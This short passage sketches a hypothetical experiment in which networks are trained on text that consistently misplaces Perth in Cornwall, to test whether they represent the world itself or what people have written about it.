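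To test whether networks represent the world or what people have written about it, researchers could train several of them on text with a planted error, such as many documents that consistently put Perth in Cornwall. Those networks would probably all represent Perth in the same wrong place, and a network trained on satellite images would represent it somewhere else.
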